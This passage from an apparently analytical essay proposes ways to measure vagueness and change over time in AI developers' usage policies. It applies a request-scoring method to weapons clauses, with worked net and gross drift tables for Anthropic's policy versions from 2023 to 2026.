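Other researchers have tried to score such vagueness directly. Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, collected vague terms from 15 privacy policies and sorted them into types. These include conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("generally"), expressions of possibility ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). They then showed people pairs of statements and asked which was clearer. From the answers they ranked the terms with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each term a score b and assumes that

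chance that people judge term 1 vaguer than term 2 = e^b₁ / (e^b₁ + e^b₂)

If one term scores a point higher than another, people should judge it vaguer about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict the vagueness of a sentence that combines several such terms. *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) turned this approach into a score for whole policies and used it to test whether disclosures that governments require are less ambiguous than those companies write freely.

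This method would catch some of the unclear wording in AI policies. It would flag "appropriate" in "appropriate levels of human judgment", and "may" and "certain" in Anthropic's paragraph on "certain governmental customers". But OpenAI's ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use" would get a perfect score for clarity, despite the dispute over the drone-swarm trial, because it contains none of the hedging terms the method looks for. The method would miss that the scope of "use" is unclear.

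*VASH* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures vagueness by scoring how broad a policy's nouns are. It extracted 8,229 terms from privacy policies and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which were broader than others, so that "information" sits above "email address". A term's score, from 0 to 100, is higher if it has many narrower terms beneath it and few broader ones above it. The method also looks for "false vagueness", where a policy uses a broad term but then explains it with specific ones. In 75,145 policies from 2016 to 2025, *VASH* found an average of about 100 vagueness-related terms and eight cases of false vagueness per policy.

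The idea of false vagueness is useful for clauses like Anthropic's current one, which covers weapons functions "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", because the examples make it clearer. But a program might also classify the end of OpenAI's clause, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE", as an explanation, even though it specifies which weapons the clause covers and not which activities count as using them.

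Zhou and colleagues report that their scores closely match human judgment, but also that people who label vague sentences often disagree with each other. Although this disagreement is a defect in the data for training a classifier, it is useful evidence for studying usage policies, because a rule that careful readers interpret differently is unclear in the way that matters to customers. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, by Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues, similarly treated gaps between readers' interpretations as a sign that a policy may mislead the public.

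The choice of readers matters because members of the public may be poor judges of whether a weapons clause has become clearer. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, gave large samples of Americans either vague or explicit excerpts from real privacy policies and found that explicit wording made no difference, though many people had read closely. Bhatia and colleagues, however, found that people were less willing to share personal information as the wording became vaguer. Compliance lawyers, defence contractors and engineers are better judges of a weapons clause, since they have to act on it.

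### Scoring requests instead of words

To measure drift, researchers can write a list of specific requests before looking at the policies, then have several coders score each request against each version. Coders should read the whole policy, as a customer would have to. A request scores −1 if the policy forbids it, +1 if the policy permits it, and 0 if the wording is unclear or the developer reserves the decision. If nothing in the policy bears on the request, it also scores +1, since customers may do what the terms don't forbid.

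Each request also gets a weight, w, that reflects how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. The change between two versions is then:

- net drift = the sum over all requests of w × (new score − old score)
- gross drift = the same sum, but ignoring minus signs, so every change counts as positive

Net drift ranges from −2 (every request goes from permitted to forbidden) to +2 (the reverse), so a positive number means the policy became looser. Gross drift ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how much the policy changed, regardless of direction. If a company permits a use it had forbidden and forbids one of equal weight that it had permitted, net drift is zero but gross drift is positive.

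Net and gross drift also behave differently over several versions of a policy. Suppose an army wants to plan its food deliveries with ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy scored −1 on this request in 2023, when it banned military use; +1 from January 2024, when the ban was gone; and 0 from October 2025, when it began to require approval for national security work. Net drift is +1, and gross drift is 2 + 1 = 3, because gross drift includes both the loosening in 2024 and the partial reversal in 2025. Comparing only the first and last versions would give the same net drift but a gross drift of only 1.

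Unclearness can be measured as the share of coder pairs who gave a request different scores. Five coders make ten pairs. If three of them think the policy permits a request and two think it forbids it, six of the ten pairs disagree, so the unclearness is 0.6. This measure misses cases where all five coders score a request 0, because they agree that the answer is open. The number of zeros is therefore worth reporting too, and coders can note whether each one comes from vague wording, which better drafting could fix, or from a discretion clause.

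Careless coding also produces disagreement, which can be detected by including a few requests with obvious answers, such as designing a nerve agent or proofreading a school newsletter. Replacing the companies' names and shuffling the versions also helps, because coders who admire Anthropic might otherwise judge its wording more favorably than the same words from Meta, as Eisenberg's theory predicts. Language models can do a first pass, but five runs of one model aren't five independent coders, because they share the same biases.

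The final step is to record whether the company described each change specifically, published a notice that left it out, or published nothing. A notice alone doesn't show that the company disclosed a particular change. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* explained its 2024 policy but also covered its consumer terms and privacy policy, so a coder has to check whether it described the new weapons wording. The share of gross drift that each company specifically announced can then be compared across companies.

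### Anthropic's weapons clause as an example

The simplest alternative to scoring is to count shared words. In 2023 the main verbs in Anthropic's weapons clause were design, market, distribute and utilize. In 2024 they were produce, modify, design, market and distribute. Three of the six verbs used across the two versions appear in both, an overlap of 50%.

The next two steps give the same result. The 2025 version forbade customers to produce, modify, design or illegally acquire weapons. Of the six verbs found in either that version or the previous one, three appear in both. The first bullet of the November 2026 version lists develop, produce, modify, design and test, and again shares three of six verbs with the 2025 version. Someone who missed the 2025 version and compared 2024 directly with 2026 would get three of seven.

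Quite different changes produced these identical figures, from the loss of "utilize" in 2024 to the tightening of 2026. Overlap can't show the direction of a change, because swapping the old and new versions gives the same result. It also counts "utilize" and "operate" as unrelated, and it depends on which bullets you compare. For example, "acquire" moved to another bullet in 2026, so it can look deleted if you compare only the original one.

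Word overlap also misses the exception for governments, which is in the policy's introduction. A program that compared only the weapons clause would report the same change for a gun shop and an intelligence agency, although from June 2024 Anthropic could relax the clause for the agency.

The table's scores for six requests are illustrative, since they come from a single reading rather than several independent coders. In each cell, the first number is for any customer on the public terms, and the second is for a government body that can negotiate its own contract.

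| Request | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the casing of a warhead | −1 / −1 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Calculate firing angles for a howitzer | −1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Advertise a lawful sale of used rifles | −1 / −1 | −1 / 0 | +1 / +1 | +1 / +1 |
| Explain how to fit a new stock to a rifle | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
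| Design a device for wrecking unmanned radar masts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Steer unarmed drones into formation with armed ones | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The howitzer request's score changes to 0 in 2024 because only the rule on violence might still have covered it. The rifle stock scores 0 in 2023 because none of the four verbs fits it well, but Anthropic also forbade use "in connection with" the activities it listed, which could cover almost anything to do with guns. A year later the clause listed modification, so the request was clearly prohibited.

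From 2024, every score of −1 becomes 0 for the government body, because Anthropic may lift the ban by contract. The advertisement is the only request that the later public policy permits outright, so the government body needs no exception for it.

With equal weights, each request counts for one sixth:

| Change | Verb overlap | Ordinary customer: net | Ordinary customer: gross | Government body: net | Government body: gross |
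|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 3 of 6 | +0.33 | 0.33 | +0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 3 of 6 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 of 8 (2023 against 2026) | 0 | 1.00 | +0.67 | 0.67 |

For the ordinary customer, the policy is exactly as strict in 2026 as it was in 2023, although its strictness changed a good deal in between. For the government body, it became looser, mostly because of the paragraph added in 2024. The policy also became clearer for the ordinary customer, whose open answers fell from three out of six to one, and less clear for the government body, whose open answers rose from three to five.

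The announcements can be scored too. From 2024 to 2025, only the rifle advertisement's score changes. Anthropic's summary left out the weapons clause, so the company specifically announced none of that drift, though it had said it was summarising only "some of the changes". The step to 2026 is harder to code because Anthropic described most of that rewrite as clarification. If Anthropic is right that the old rules already covered the howitzer and the radar masts, both should have scored −1 in 2025 and there was no drift. Scoring the text as it stood at the time is better, because customers in 2025 couldn't read an explanation that Anthropic published in 2026.

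### How far to trust the numbers

The largest gap is in the government scores. The five zeros for November 2026 mean that Anthropic can decide under the public text, and it may already have done so in a signed contract. Net drift for that customer since 2023 is +1.5 if the contract permits all five requests and −0.17 if it forbids them all. A careful study would report this range instead of the +0.67 in the table. Court papers and records requests can narrow the range.

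The result also depends on which documents coders include. Anthropic's June 2024 post kept the weapons restriction in force for agencies that had exceptions. If coders include the post, the warhead and the howitzer stay at −1 for those agencies in 2024, and net drift in the first step falls from +0.50 to +0.17. Including it is reasonable for 2024 but risky for 2026, because the Pentagon's permissions seem to have grown since then. Researchers should publish results both with and without such statements.

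The choice of requests can change the conclusion. The rifle advertisement has little to do with war, and it is the only request in the table that moved from forbidden to permitted for ordinary customers. Without it, the net drift for those customers from 2023 to 2026 is −0.40 instead of 0, and Anthropic's public policy has clearly become stricter. Both lists are valid, because the full list measures rules on weapons in general and the shorter one is closer to a measure of military rules. But a critic or a company could choose whichever list supported the conclusion they wanted.

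The best protection against bias is to choose the requests and their weights before anyone reads the policy versions, and to let people with opposing interests contribute. A defence contractor and a human rights group could each propose ten requests. Publishing the score for every request lets readers apply their own weights. They should be suspicious of an index that reports only a total. Anthropic scores 39.5 out of 100 for consumers on the ConductAtlas User-Protection Index, but that score is based on matters such as arbitration, data sharing and liability, with no weight given to weapons or surveillance.

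A fixed list of requests also goes out of date. In 2023, few people would have thought to include an AI agent that runs a drone workshop on its own. When a new kind of use appears, coders can add it to the list and score older versions of the policy on it too. These results should be reported separately, because an old policy will often be unclear about a use its developer hadn't foreseen. Combining them with the other results would make the policy seem vaguer than customers found it at the time.

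The scores also measure a policy's text, not the developer's behaviour. OpenAI's old ban would score −1 on nearly every military request, even though the Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while the ban was in force. Conversely, Anthropic blocked drone projects before its policy mentioned arming drones. Either the policy or its enforcement can change without the other.

Researchers could send the same requests to the models and count refusals, but asking for a warhead design would break Anthropic's policy even as a test, so they would need permission or milder requests. A refusal also doesn't show what the policy forbids. Anthropic now states that a block by its safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation", and a model may also answer a forbidden request. Refusals, bans and reported uses therefore belong in a separate column. Each entry needs the date and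 the name of the model, because a developer can replace the model without changing the policy.
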